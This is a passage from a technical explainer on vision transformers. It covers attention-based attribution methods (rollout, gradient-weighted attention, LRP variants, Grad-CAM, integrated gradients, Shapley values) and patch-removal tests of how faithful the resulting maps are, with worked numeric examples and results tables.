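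| First ten attention layers | Accuracy, all of ImageNet | Accuracy, 10% of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention, trained | 79.1% | 47.8% |
| Local start, trained | 82.2% | 59.7% |
| Local start, frozen | 78.6% | 54.3% |
| Random start, frozen | 73.7% | 44.8% |

A local start helped most when data were scarce, which agrees with the idea that local attention is useful but takes many images to learn. The frozen model never learned any queries or keys in ten of its 12 layers, yet it was only half a point less accurate than the ordinary model on the full dataset. Its frozen heads weren't purely local, because half of their attention came from the untrained queries and keys, but they were good enough for the MLPs and the last two layers to work with. *Locality-Attending Vision Transformer* (2026) reports that an add-on that encourages local attention improved both classification and the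 labelling of image regions.

These experiments concern what helps a model on average. They don't identify the patches behind any particular prediction.

### From routing to prediction

Attention distance describes how information travels between patches. Its formula contains no value vectors or class scores, so it can't show whether the classifier uses the edges and textures that a local head may pass on. Raghu and colleagues found that distance is related to the kind of features a head produces. When they compared groups of first-layer heads with the early layers of a convolutional network, the similarity fell steadily as the heads' attention distance grew. This comparison doesn't measure how the classifier uses those features.

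In later layers, a short attention distance means that a patch attends to nearby tokens, but these may contain information from elsewhere in the image. The amount of such information varies between models. Raghu and colleagues compared final patch tokens with the original image patches. In models that classify from the CLS token, tokens away from the border were most similar to their own patch, which they attribute to the residual connections. This similarity was much weaker in models that classify from the average of the patch tokens. It was also weak in CLIP, by Liu and colleagues' measure.

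Heo and colleagues left the last layer out of their measurements because, in a model that classifies from the CLS token alone, attention between patches in that layer can't affect the output.

Training doesn't shape this attention directly either. No error signal comes back through the final patch tokens, so the last layer's query matrix is trained only through the CLS token's query, and the patches' queries are a by-product. This complicates the comparison by Walmer and colleagues, because MAE and BEiT are trained to reconstruct patches, so their last-layer patch attention affects the training loss. In models trained only through the CLS token, a long attention distance in the last layer may not reflect a learned preference for distant patches.

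Patch-to-patch attention seems to matter little near the end of the network. Bhojanapalli and colleagues removed it from several of the last layers of a ViT-B/16 model, leaving only attention between patches and the CLS token, and accuracy changed relatively little. Removing it from the first layers caused a large drop in accuracy.

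## Methods that turn attention into an attribution map

An attribution map gives each patch a score that should match its influence on the output. The usual last-layer attention map falls short because it leaves out the earlier layers, the value vectors and the class. Several methods keep the attention weights and add some of the missing information. Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and Shapley values come from work on other kinds of model and don't need attention weights.

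### Rollout: tracing attention back to the input

Tokens in later layers mix information from many parts of the input, so Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout to trace attention weights back to the input (*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, 2020). Their models processed text, but the calculation is the same for images.

Rollout first averages the heads in each layer, which gives one weight table W per layer. It then mixes W half and half with the identity table I, in which each token attends only to itself:

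A = 0.5W + 0.5I

The identity represents the residual connection. Finally, rollout multiplies the mixed tables of all L layers:

rollout = A_L · … · A₂ · A₁

The matrix multiplication takes the product of the weights along each path from the CLS token back to an input patch and sums these products over all paths to that patch. The map is the CLS row of the result, without the CLS token's own entry.

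The example model has two layers and takes a CLS token and two patches, p1 and p2, as input. Each cell lists a token's attention weights on CLS, p1 and p2, in that order.

| Token | Layer 1 | Layer 1, mixed | Layer 2 | Layer 2, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLS | 0, ½, ½ | ½, ¼, ¼ | 0, 1, 0 | ½, ½, 0 |
| p1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, ½, ½ | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| p2 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

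The last layer's attention map gives everything to p1. But in layer 1, p1 attended only to p2, so by layer 2 its token also contains information from p2. Rollout takes this into account. The CLS token's mixed row in layer 2 puts half its weight on CLS and half on p1, so rollout adds half of each of those tokens' mixed rows from layer 1:

½ (½, ¼, ¼) + ½ (0, ½, ½) = (0.25, 0.375, 0.375)

The two patches get 0.375 each. The other 0.25 goes to the CLS token's starting vector, which is the same for every image.

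This tie depends on the identity matrix. If we multiply the original tables without it, p2 gets all the credit, because the CLS token attends to p1 and p1 had attended to p2. The same weights can therefore result in all the credit going to p1, all of it going to p2, or half going to each. The half-and-half mixture assumes that the attention step and the residual connection contribute equally for every token in every layer, and rollout includes no check of this against the actual vectors.

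In a 12-layer model, multiplying out the mixed tables gives 4,096 terms, one for each way of choosing either attention or identity in every layer. The last-layer map is one of these terms and has a weight of 1/4,096, so a rollout map can look very different from the last-layer map of the same model.

Rollout still ignores the value vectors. If the value matrix in layer 1 turned p2's token into zeros, p2 would pass on nothing, but its rollout score would still be 0.375. Rollout can overrate attention sinks for the same reason. If every token, including the sink itself, put half its attention on one sink in all 12 layers, that sink would get almost exactly half of the rollout total, even if its value vectors were zero.

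Rollout returns the same map for every class. It also can't subtract, so it may give a patch a high score by adding up positive and negative effects that should cancel, as *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* points out. Abnar and Zuidema themselves advise caution in interpreting the weights, because the method makes many simplifying assumptions.

They also proposed attention flow, which treats the mixed weights as pipe capacities. For each patch, it computes the maximum flow from the CLS token in the last layer down to that patch. The narrowest pipe on a path limits its flow, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along the path. In the example, p1 can receive 0.5 through its own token and 0.25 through the CLS token, for a total of 0.75, and p2 can also receive 0.75. These two values sum to more than 1 because the method computes each patch's flow separately, as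 if no other patch used the pipes.

Attention flow misses the same things as rollout and takes far more computation. According to Abnar and Zuidema, the computation is proportional to dn² for rollout and d²n⁴ for attention flow, where d is the number of layers and n the number of tokens. For ViT-Base/16, these expressions equal about 466,000 and 217 billion. "Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization" left attention flow out of its experiments because of the computation required.

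### Weighting attention by its effect on the class score

A single backward pass, the calculation also used in training, gives the gradient of a class score with respect to every attention weight. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) uses these gradients to decide which attention weights count toward the attribution map.

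In each head, they multiply every attention weight by its gradient, set negative products to zero, and average over the heads:

Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

Here A is one head's weight table, ∇A holds the gradients, ⊙ multiplies the two tables entry by entry, and ⁺ sets negative entries to zero. The map starts as the identity table, R = I, and each layer in turn updates it:

R ← R + ĀR

The CLS row of the final R is the map for the chosen class.

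In the last layer, this takes the value vectors into account. If we ignore the later MLP and normalisation, the gradient of a class score with respect to the CLS token's weight on a patch is the patch's projected value. The map therefore shows each patch's contribution to the class score, with negative contributions set to zero. In the earlier example with three invented patches, the values for patches A, B and C are 0.07, 0.40 and 0 in the "dog" map, and 0.07, 0 and 0.30 in the "cat" map. Patch B is now the brightest for "dog" and patch C for "cat", instead of patch A for both.

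The gradient treats each attention weight as if it could change while the others stayed fixed, so the map misses the fact that lowering one weight raises others. The map gives patch A only 0.07, although blocking that patch raised the score for "dog" from 0.37 to 1.00.

Because R + ĀR equals (I + Ā)R, the update rule multiplies layers much as rollout does. But each gradient already describes the effect on the final class score, so a path through two layers includes that effect twice. Doubling all the class scores would double every one-step path and quadruple every two-step path, which could change the map even though the ranking of the classes would stay the same.

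The same researchers' earlier method, in "Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization", multiplies the gradients by relevance scores instead of attention weights. Computing these scores requires special rules for every kind of layer, and the later method is simpler because it doesn't need those rules.

Two variants focus on which heads and layers to include. *GMAR* (2025) keeps rollout but replaces the plain average over heads with a weighted one. A head's weight is the overall size of its gradients for the predicted class, measured as either the sum of their absolute values or the square root of the sum of their squares. Because size has no sign, a head that lowers the class score can weigh as much as one that raises it. A head's attention pattern is also the same for every class, so if a head attends equally to a dog and a cat, no head weight can separate them. The published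 algorithm computes one weight per head number and uses it in every layer, although head 3 of one layer has no particular connection to head 3 of another.

*FocusViT* (Ali, Raza and colleagues, 2026) combines attention with class gradients, weights each head separately and skips some layers. It chooses the layers by how faithful the resulting maps are on validation images. This makes sense if the faithfulness measure is sound, but it makes a later good result on the same measure weaker evidence that the maps are faithful.

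### What discarding negative evidence costs

Setting negative products to zero makes patches that lower a class's score look the same as patches with no effect. Patch C lowered the score for "dog" by 0.10, but the map shows it as 0. If a model gives "dog" and "cat" similar scores, the user can't see which patches count against "dog".

Chefer and colleagues' method can make a patch look important when its effects cancel out, because it sets negative values to zero before averaging over the heads. If a patch adds 0.4 to the class score through one head and subtracts 0.4 through another, its net contribution is zero, but the method gives it a score of (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2.

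Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, asked why nearly everyone keeps only the positive gradients. They computed the map using positive gradients, signed gradients and absolute values. The maps made with absolute values couldn't distinguish between classes. In photographs with two kinds of animal, the signed version gave positive scores to the animal whose class was being explained and negative scores to the other, with less background noise than the positive version.

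But in photographs of a single object, the signed map often failed to cover the object. Cui and colleagues explain that all 1,000 classes then depend on the same region, so the signs within it reflect competition with 999 other classes. They got more complete maps by adding an object of another class to the image.

The original maps may not have needed fixing. A signed map that leaves out part of a dog looks less plausible, but the model may not use that part, or the positive and negative effects there may cancel. Adding a second object also changes the input, so the new map explains the classification of a different picture.

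Keeping the signs while multiplying layers causes another problem. Suppose p2's information reaches the CLS token only through p1, and both steps have negative gradients, so both lower the class score. The product of two negative numbers is positive, so this path increases p2's value in the map.

Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, avoid this by adding the layers instead of multiplying them. Their method, BiCAM, computes patch i's score as

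score of patch i = Σₗ Σₕ αᵢ (vᵢ · g)

where the sums run over layers and heads, αᵢ is the CLS token's weight on the patch, vᵢ is the patch's value vector, and g is the gradient of the class score with respect to the head's output for the CLS token. This is the contribution formula with the gradient in place of the classifier's list of numbers. The gradient includes the later layers, at least for small changes. BiCAM keeps negative scores throughout. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the map for "tusker" is positive on the elephant and negative on the zebra, and the map for "zebra" is the reverse.

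Su and Luo use only the last two-thirds of the layers, 8 of 12 in ViT-Base. They also divide the attention scores by 2 before the softmax, which evens out the weights. Two patches whose weights differ by a factor of 100 in the model differ by a factor of 10 in the formula, so the map doesn't add up the contributions the model made. Su and Luo chose these values largely because they made the maps match marked objects best, although using all the layers, or a larger divisor, did slightly better in tests that removed patches.

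BiCAM doesn't trace attention between patches, so it assigns each score to a token's position, even if the token's content came from elsewhere in the image. Su and Luo point out that a negative score measures the effect of a very small change, so removing the patch wouldn't necessarily raise the class score.

*Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* (Brocki, Binda and Chung, 2023) had already introduced a signed map made from the last layer alone. The method multiplies each number in a patch token entering that layer by the gradient of the class score with respect to that number, then adds up the products to get a score for the patch. Changing a token also changes its key, and therefore every token's share of the CLS token's attention. The token's gradient therefore includes the competition between patches, which the gradient of a single attention weight leaves out. The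 patch scores are approximate because the class score doesn't depend linearly on the tokens, and they explain only the last layer and the classifier.

### Relevance propagation: dividing up the class score

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the class score and distributes it backwards through the network, one layer at a time, until every part of the input has a share. The shares, called relevance, must obey a conservation rule:

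Σ relevance in layer ℓ = Σ relevance in layer ℓ + 1 = class score

If the rule holds at every layer, the values in the final map add up to the class score. Attention weights and gradients don't generally add up to it.

In a layer that adds up weighted inputs, LRP gives each input relevance in proportion to its contribution. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a sum of 4, and the sum has a relevance of 2, the inputs get 1.5 and 0.5. The activation function inside an MLP transforms each number separately, and relevance passes through it unchanged, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025). Early versions of LRP for transformers skipped the MLPs.

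Residual connections are harder to handle because the two branches can nearly cancel. If a token's previous value is 101 and the layer adds −100, the result is 1. A relevance of 1 then splits into 101 and −100, which add up correctly but are each about 100 times the relevance being split. "Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization" rescales the relevance in the two branches so that each branch's total stays between zero and the incoming relevance.

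Attention multiplies the attention weights by the value vectors, and both depend on the image. Doubling either one doubles the product, so a rule based on this sensitivity gives the full relevance to each, which doubles the total. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) gives half to each. The half that goes to the attention weights continues through the softmax to the queries and keys. Other versions of LRP treat the attention weights as constants and send all the relevance to the values.

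Splitting the relevance of every product equally between its two factors makes the explanation depend on how the multiplications are grouped, even though the output is the same. If a network multiplies three numbers as (a × b) × c, then c gets half the relevance and a and b get a quarter each. If it computes a × (b × c) instead, a gets half. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) criticises the product rule for this inconsistency and also identifies the softmax rule as a major source of error in language models.

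For the softmax, Achtibat and colleagues use a Taylor approximation, which replaces the function with a straight line near its current input. If patch i has attention score xᵢ before the softmax and weight aᵢ after it, and its weight has received relevance Rᵢ, the score gets

xᵢ (Rᵢ − aᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ)

The bracket is positive when a patch's relevance is larger than its share of attention would suggest. For "dog" in the three-patch example, half of each contribution goes to the attention weights, so patch A's weight receives 0.035 out of a total of 0.185. The bracket is 0.035 − 0.7 × 0.185 = −0.09, which correctly indicates that patch A's share of the attention is larger than its share of the contributions to "dog".

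Multiplying by xᵢ can undo this. If patch A's attention score is 2, the rule gives it −0.19. Subtracting 3 from every score in the row leaves the attention weights unchanged, but patch A's score becomes −1 and the rule gives it +0.09. Many implementations add a constant to the keys, which shifts all the scores in a row by the same amount. The straight-line approximation also leaves a remainder that isn't assigned to any patch, so the total can change at this step.

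Normalisation also needs its own rule. Doubling every number in a token doesn't change its normalised version, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying each number by the output's sensitivity to it therefore gives products that add up to zero, and a rule based on these products would make the total relevance zero. Achtibat and colleagues instead treat the scaling factor as fixed and pass relevance through normalisation unchanged.

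Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, found that such losses are easy to miss. They applied AttnLRP's rules to five models that shrink the patch grid or use other forms of attention, and used ordinary gradients for operations the rules didn't cover. The total relevance fell to exactly zero deep in some networks and grew several times over in others. The maps could still peak on the object, so they still did well on a test of whether the brightest point was in the right place. HiLRP breaks these models into four basic kinds of operation, each with a rule that conserves relevance.

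In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) found another loss of relevance at the start of the network, where the model adds a position vector to each patch token. Earlier versions of LRP left out the position vector's share of the relevance, which breaks the conservation rule. They divide the relevance between content and position in proportion to what each adds to the token. If a number in the token is 1.0, with 0.8 from the content and 0.2 from the position, a relevance of 2 splits into 1.6 for content and 0.4 for position.

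Bakish and colleagues' final map adds the share for a patch's position to the share for its content, so a patch can be bright because of its position alone. A user who wants to know whether the content mattered would need to see the two shares separately. The map also keeps only the positive parts. If any part is negative, the map therefore adds up to more than the class score, even though the earlier steps keep the two equal.

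Conservation helps find errors in the calculation, but it doesn't make a map faithful. A map that gave each of the 196 patches an equal share of the class score would satisfy conservation.

In *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) focus on the weights of the heads and the share of the residual connection, both of which rollout fixes in advance. Their method, GradSkip, favours heads that attend to tokens with large gradients and heads with very uneven attention, which they take as a sign of focus on a meaningful region. Favouring uneven attention could also favour heads dominated by attention sinks.

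GradSkip divides relevance between attention and the residual connection separately for each image and layer. It compares the size of a layer's output with the size of its input, both weighted by the output's gradients. But a layer's output includes its input through the residual connection, so if a layer left its input unchanged, the two sizes would be equal and half of the relevance would still go through attention.

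The method starts with the gradients of the patch tokens that leave the last layer. In ViT-Base/16 these gradients are all zero because the classifier uses only the CLS vector, so the method would have to start from an earlier point. It also uses absolute values, so its relevance scores represent shares of importance and can't indicate evidence against a class.

### Grad-CAM and integrated gradients

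Grad-CAM was the standard method for producing class-specific heatmaps from convolutional networks. It uses a late layer's feature maps, each of which records how strongly one learned feature appears at each place in the image. It averages the gradient of the class score over each feature map to get one weight per feature, then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero.

A vision transformer has no obvious equivalent of these feature maps, so "Grad-CAM" can mean different calculations. Chefer and colleagues use the heads' attention maps in the last layer as feature maps. Each head then gets one weight for the whole image, whereas their own method has a separate gradient for every patch. In the three-patch example, the single head's weight would be the average projected value, 0.37 for "dog" and 0.53 for "cat", so both maps would have the same shape as raw attention, with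 patch A brightest. This version can distinguish between classes only if the heads attend to different places.

Brocki and colleagues describe another version that uses the output of the final attention step. If a model classifies from the CLS token alone, the patches' gradients are zero at that point, so the method has to use tokens from before that step. The method also assumes that a feature means the same thing everywhere in the image, because it gives the feature the same weight in every patch.

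Integrated gradients follows the class score from a baseline image, such as a black one, to the actual image. For each pixel value xᵢ with baseline value x′ᵢ, the score is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average gradient of the class score along the straight line from x′ to x

Adding up the scores of the 768 colour values in each patch gives a map of patches. The scores for the whole image add up to the class score for the image minus the class score for the baseline.

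Averaging the gradient along the line helps when the class score has levelled off. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 as a feature gets brighter, reaches 1 at half brightness and then stays there. At full brightness the gradient is zero, so multiplying the gradient by the input gives the feature no credit. The average gradient along the line is 1, so the feature gets credit for the full change in the score.

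The result depends on the baseline. If the baseline is black, a black pixel has xᵢ = x′ᵢ and always gets zero, so a dog's black fur gets no credit even if it matters to the classification. The images along the line are then dimmed versions of the photograph, which the model may treat differently from ordinary photographs. "Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization" notes that integrated gradients can be computed for any class, but that in practice the maps for different classes look similar.

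Brocki and colleagues also apply the method to the tokens entering the last layer, with vectors of zeros as the baseline and 50 steps along the line. This avoids dimmed images, but it explains only the last layer.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's profit among its members. For an image, the members are patches and the profit is the model's probability for a class. A patch's Shapley value is the average change in that probability when the patch joins a set of other patches:

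φᵢ = (1/d) Σ_S [v(S with i) − v(S)] / C(d − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every set S of patches that doesn't include patch i. Here d is the number of patches, v(S) is the probability when the model receives only the patches in S, and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. The formula averages within each set size and then over all sizes.

Shapley values handle redundant evidence better than removing one patch at a time. Suppose two patches show the same dog, and the probability of "dog" is 0.9 with either or both of them and 0 with neither. Removing either patch alone changes nothing, so both would get a score of 0. The Shapley value of each is 0.45, because the patch added first raises the probability by 0.9, the other adds nothing, and each comes first in half of the possible orders.

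With 196 patches there are about 10⁵⁹ sets, so researchers have to estimate Shapley values. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) report in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* that KernelSHAP, a common sampling method, needed more than 100,000 runs of a vision transformer for its estimates to settle. They trained a second vision transformer to predict the Shapley values of all patches in a single run.

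To remove a patch, Covert and colleagues block attention to it before the softmax in every layer, so the remaining patches share the attention weight it would have received. The scores therefore include the competition for attention that gradient-weighted maps miss. But an ordinary classifier was not trained on images with missing patches and may respond strangely to them, so they fine-tune a copy, which they call a surrogate, to reproduce the original's predictions when random patches are missing.

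The Shapley values then explain the surrogate, which can rely on patches that the original classifier ignores. An ideal surrogate predicts the original classifier's average output over images that share the visible patches. In the example of X-rays stamped with a hospital name, the original classifier might use only the lungs. A surrogate given only the name of the hospital with many pneumonia cases should still predict pneumonia more often, because the original usually does so for images from that hospital. The name then gets credit although the original classifier never uses it. A model trained from the start with missing patches needs no surrogate, so this problem doesn't arise in the same way.

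The second network's estimates of the Shapley values can also be wrong. Covert and colleagues prove that its training loss sets an upper limit on the average error, but users can't easily check the error for one image. Su and Luo cite a training time of 19 hours for a dataset with 10 classes, and they left the method out of their ImageNet comparisons because they couldn't scale it to 1,000 classes.

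Covert and colleagues explain that attention flow adds up the influence of separate patches, so it can't represent two patches that matter only together, or two that can replace each other. Other researchers have connected attention flow with Shapley values, which might suggest a way to get those values with little computation, but the result would miss these interactions.

### The methods side by side

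In the table, "through gradients" means that a method uses the value vectors only through their effect on the gradients. A forward pass is one ordinary run of the model.

| Method | Uses values | Class-specific | Signed | Layers used | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | no | no | no | last | one forward pass |
| Rollout | no | no | no | all | one forward pass |
| Attention flow | no | no | no | all | one forward pass and a slow flow calculation |
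| GMAR | through gradients | only in its head weights | no | all | one forward and one backward pass |
| Gradient-weighted attention (Chefer and colleagues) | through gradients | yes | no | all | one forward and one backward pass |
| BiCAM | yes | yes | yes | last two-thirds | one forward and one backward pass |
| Gradient times token (Brocki and colleagues) | through gradients | yes | yes | last | one forward and one backward pass |
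| AttnLRP | yes | yes | yes | all | about one forward and one backward pass |
| Position-aware LRP (Bakish and colleagues) | yes | yes | not in the final map | all | about one forward and one backward pass |
| GradSkip | through gradients | yes | no | all | one forward and one backward pass |
| Grad-CAM on attention heads | through gradients | yes | no | last | one forward and one backward pass |
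| Integrated gradients | through gradients | yes, but weakly in practice | yes | all | often about 50 forward and backward passes |
| Learned Shapley values | through the model's output | yes | yes | all | hours of training, then one forward pass |

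## Removing patches to test whether a map is faithful

Attribution methods often give different maps for the same prediction, so they can't all be faithful. Researchers usually compare them by removing patches in order of a map's scores and recording how the model's confidence changes. In most of these tests, attention maps do better than a random order and worse than the best methods that use class gradients. The size of both gaps depends heavily on how the tester removes the patches.

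### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test starts with the full image and removes patches step by step, beginning with the highest score. After each step the model classifies what is left, and the tester records the probability of the class that the map explains. If the map is faithful, this probability should fall early. An insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the patches in the same order, so the probability should rise early. (When Dallain and colleagues revealed images in order of DINO's attention, they were in effect running an insertion test.)

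The probabilities form a curve, and the area under it summarizes the test as one number. If the horizontal axis is the share of patches removed or restored, from 0 to 1, the area is the average probability over the test. A faithful map should give a low area for deletion and a high area for insertion.

Suppose an image has ten patches, four of which show a dog. The model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 as long as at least one of the four remains, and 0 otherwise.

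| Map | Order of the patches | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | four dog patches, then background | 0.315 | 0.855 |
| One patch missed | three dog patches, background, last dog patch | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| Reversed | background, then four dog patches | 0.855 | 0.315 |

The map that misses one dog patch gets the same deletion area as the reversed map, because the leftover patch keeps the probability at 0.9 until the end. Insertion distinguishes these two maps, but it can't distinguish the complete map from the one with a missed patch, because a single dog patch restores the full probability. So it makes sense to report both the deletion and insertion areas.

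Deleting or inserting patches in a random order provides a baseline. The area should be about the same in both tests, since deleting a random 30% of the patches leaves the same kind of image as inserting a random 70%. Without this baseline, a map's area is hard to interpret, because it also depends on the model's confidence on the original image and its prediction for an empty one.

### Ways to remove a patch

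A standard vision transformer takes a full grid of patches, so to remove one, the tester must either replace it or change the computation.

The simplest way to remove a patch is to replace it with black. Few training images contain black squares, so the probability may fall because the picture looks strange and not because evidence is missing. Replacing a patch with the image's mean colour is less extreme, but it can leave the outline of the removed object. If a map marks exactly the patches that show a dog, the filled area has the shape of a dog. Blurring keeps the rough colours and shapes, which the model may still use as evidence.

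A filled patch also remains an input token, so other tokens can attend to it and receive its value vector. Since attention sinks tend to form on plain patches, a plain fill might create new ones.

Attention masking, which Covert and colleagues used to estimate Shapley values, blocks attention to the patch in every layer, so it needs no fill and leaves the other patches' pixels unchanged. Masking can have side effects too, because most classifiers never trained with missing patches. If the masked patch is an attention sink, removing it could change the output regardless of what the patch showed, because the model loses a place to put attention.

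The model can also be retrained on images with the patches already removed, so that its training data includes the gaps. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) mentions a benchmark in which Hooker and colleagues did this and found that several attribution methods performed close to a random ranking. But retraining produces a different model, whose accuracy shows whether the remaining patches contain enough information to learn from, not whether the original model used the removed ones.

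### How much a vision transformer can lose

Real photographs often contain duplicated evidence, and vision transformers remain fairly accurate when patches are missing. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, blacked out random patches of the ImageNet validation images. With half of the patches blacked out, DeiT-S classified 70% of the images correctly, while ResNet-50, a convolutional network of similar size, classified 0.1% correctly. The larger DeiT-B classified 37% correctly with 90% of the patches blacked out.

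The final CLS token also changed fairly little. In DeiT-B, its correlation with the CLS token of the intact image was 0.90 after a quarter of the patches were removed, 0.77 after half and 0.56 after three quarters.

An important patch can therefore look idle when removed alone, even if the model used it while it was there.

Naseer and colleagues also removed patches in order of attention, starting with the most attended in one test and the least attended in another. They report that vision transformers were robust in both cases. This was an early form of the removal test, but its purpose was to measure robustness. They used attention from a separate DINO model to locate the main object, so the results don't show whether a classifier's own attention map is faithful. The amounts removed are also easy to misread, because half of the total attention may lie on only a tenth of the image. Removing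 the most attended half can therefore remove far fewer patches than removing the least attended half.

### A breast MRI classifier

Poolpol and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests on a classifier that sorts breast MRI scans into three classes: no lesion, benign and malignant. It divides each scan into slices, uses a DINOv3 vision transformer to extract features from each slice, and combines the slices with a second transformer. The dataset had 1,022 scans, 116 of them for testing. The classifier was not very good, with an accuracy of 0.57, and it recognised 53% of the malignant cases.

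They removed patches by attention masking, in steps of 5%. The table gives the deletion areas with 95% confidence intervals, and lower is better. Gradient rollout is rollout with attention weighted by class gradients. Grad-SAM also weights attention maps by class gradients, but differently. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that keeps a separate gradient for each position.

| Map | Class-specific version | Class-agnostic version |
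|---|---|---|
| Random order | – | 0.512 (0.479–0.546) |
| Last-layer attention | – | 0.407 (0.390–0.425) |
| Rollout | – | 0.413 (0.392–0.433) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 (0.314–0.358) | 0.475 (0.445–0.504) |
| Gradient rollout | 0.336 (0.318–0.355) | 0.409 (0.392–0.425) |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 (0.394–0.430) | 0.403 (0.386–0.420) |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 (0.390–0.444) | 0.421 (0.400–0.443) |
| GMAR | 0.445 (0.413–0.476) | 0.444 (0.413–0.475) |

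Last-layer attention clearly beat the random order. Its improvement of 0.105 was about 60% of what Grad-CAM and gradient rollout achieved. Its advantage was less certain in the insertion test, where its area was 0.562 (0.524–0.601) and the random order's was 0.505 (0.471–0.539). Rollout scored 0.565 in that test and Grad-CAM scored 0.637.

Attention maps are the same for every class, so Poolpol and colleagues also made class-agnostic versions of the gradient methods. These scored between 0.403 and 0.475. Only Grad-SAM scored better than attention, and the difference was negligible. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that part of the advantage of class-specific methods comes from information about the class rather than from how they build the map.

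That is probably right, but the comparison changes two things at once. The class-agnostic maps are averaged over the three classes, and they also use absolute values of the gradients instead of positive gradients. Using absolute values mixes evidence for and against a class, which could have damaged the maps by itself. Class information also wasn't enough to make a method good, since the class-specific versions of Grad-SAM, HiResCAM and GMAR did no better than last-layer attention.

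The confidence intervals are likely too wide for comparing methods. Poolpol and colleagues averaged the limits of the three classes' intervals, which overstates the uncertainty of the average score if the classes' errors are independent. Every method also ran on the same scans, so an interval for the difference between two methods would be more informative than two separate intervals. However, the results come from one task with 116 test cases, and the paper gives two values for GMAR under attention masking, 0.445 in the main comparison and 0.412 in the comparison of removal strategies.

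A faithful map has to match what the classifier does even when the classifier is wrong, so the low accuracy is a limited concern.

### Black fill nearly erases the differences

Poolpol and colleagues repeated the deletion test for the class-specific methods, using black, white, and the lowest intensity in the scan as fills.

| Map | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
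| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Gap between random and best | 0.009 | 0.077 | 0.153 | 0.176 |

With black fill, the best method, gradient rollout, scored 0.346 (0.340–0.353), barely distinguishable from the random order's 0.355 (0.348–0.363). HiResCAM did slightly worse than random.

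This is probably because a few black patches were enough to ruin the prediction. An entirely black scan gives the same three probabilities every time, and since they sum to 1, their average over the classes is 0.333. All the areas under the black-fill curves are close to that, so the curves must have dropped to about this level within the first few steps, whichever patches were removed first. "Black" here was a value of −10 on a scale where the average intensity is 0 and one unit is one standard deviation. No test scan contained anything so dark.

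White was just as extreme, at +10, yet it left a gap of 0.077. Distance from normal intensities therefore can't be the whole explanation.

Poolpol and colleagues prefer attention masking because it removes the patch from the computation entirely. Their argument is sound, but the wider spread of scores doesn't prove it, since a removal strategy could also separate methods for a bad reason. Grad-CAM and gradient rollout took the top two places with every strategy, which is more reassuring, though the differences between them are too small to rank one above the other.

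### SaCo: removing groups separately

Deletion removes patches cumulatively, so it removes the lowest-ranked patches only after the rest of the image is gone. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) object in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* that this mixes up the effects of important and unimportant regions. They propose the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo), which removes each group of pixels separately from the intact image.

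SaCo sorts the pixels by their scores and divides them into equal groups, usually ten. It adds up the scores in each group to get the group's salience. Then it replaces one group at a time with the image's mean value and records the drop in the model's confidence. It compares every pair of groups. If the group with the higher salience causes at least as large a drop as the other, SaCo adds the difference between their saliences to a total. Otherwise it subtracts the difference. Dividing the total by the sum of all the differences gives a score between −1 and 1.

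Take three groups with saliences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 whose removal lowers the confidence by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.05.

| Pair of saliences | Difference | Drops in confidence | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 and 0.3 | −0.3 |
| 0.6 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.05 | +0.5 |
| 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 and 0.05 | +0.2 |

The total is 0.4 and the differences sum to 1.0, so SaCo is 0.4.

A random map scores zero on average, because the group with the higher salience causes the larger drop about half the time. Cumulative tests have no such fixed zero point. Wu, Kang and colleagues removed the top 30% of pixels from a photograph of a linnet, a small bird, after ranking them in three ways: by raw attention, by a gradient-based method, and at random. Confidence had fallen by more than 0.9 in all three cases and stayed there. On larger sets of images, random maps sometimes beat serious methods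 on the older measures. Integrated gradients came first on three of these measures, which remove the highest-scoring pixels first, but last on a fourth, which removes the lowest-scoring pixels first.

SaCo and the four older measures each ranked the maps of individual images by faithfulness. SaCo's rankings correlated only weakly with those of the older measures (0.18 to 0.22), which correlated with each other at 0.48 on average. Wu, Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that the older measures miss something essential. But the correlations show only that SaCo measures something different. The reasons to think it is better are the arguments about cumulative removal and random maps.

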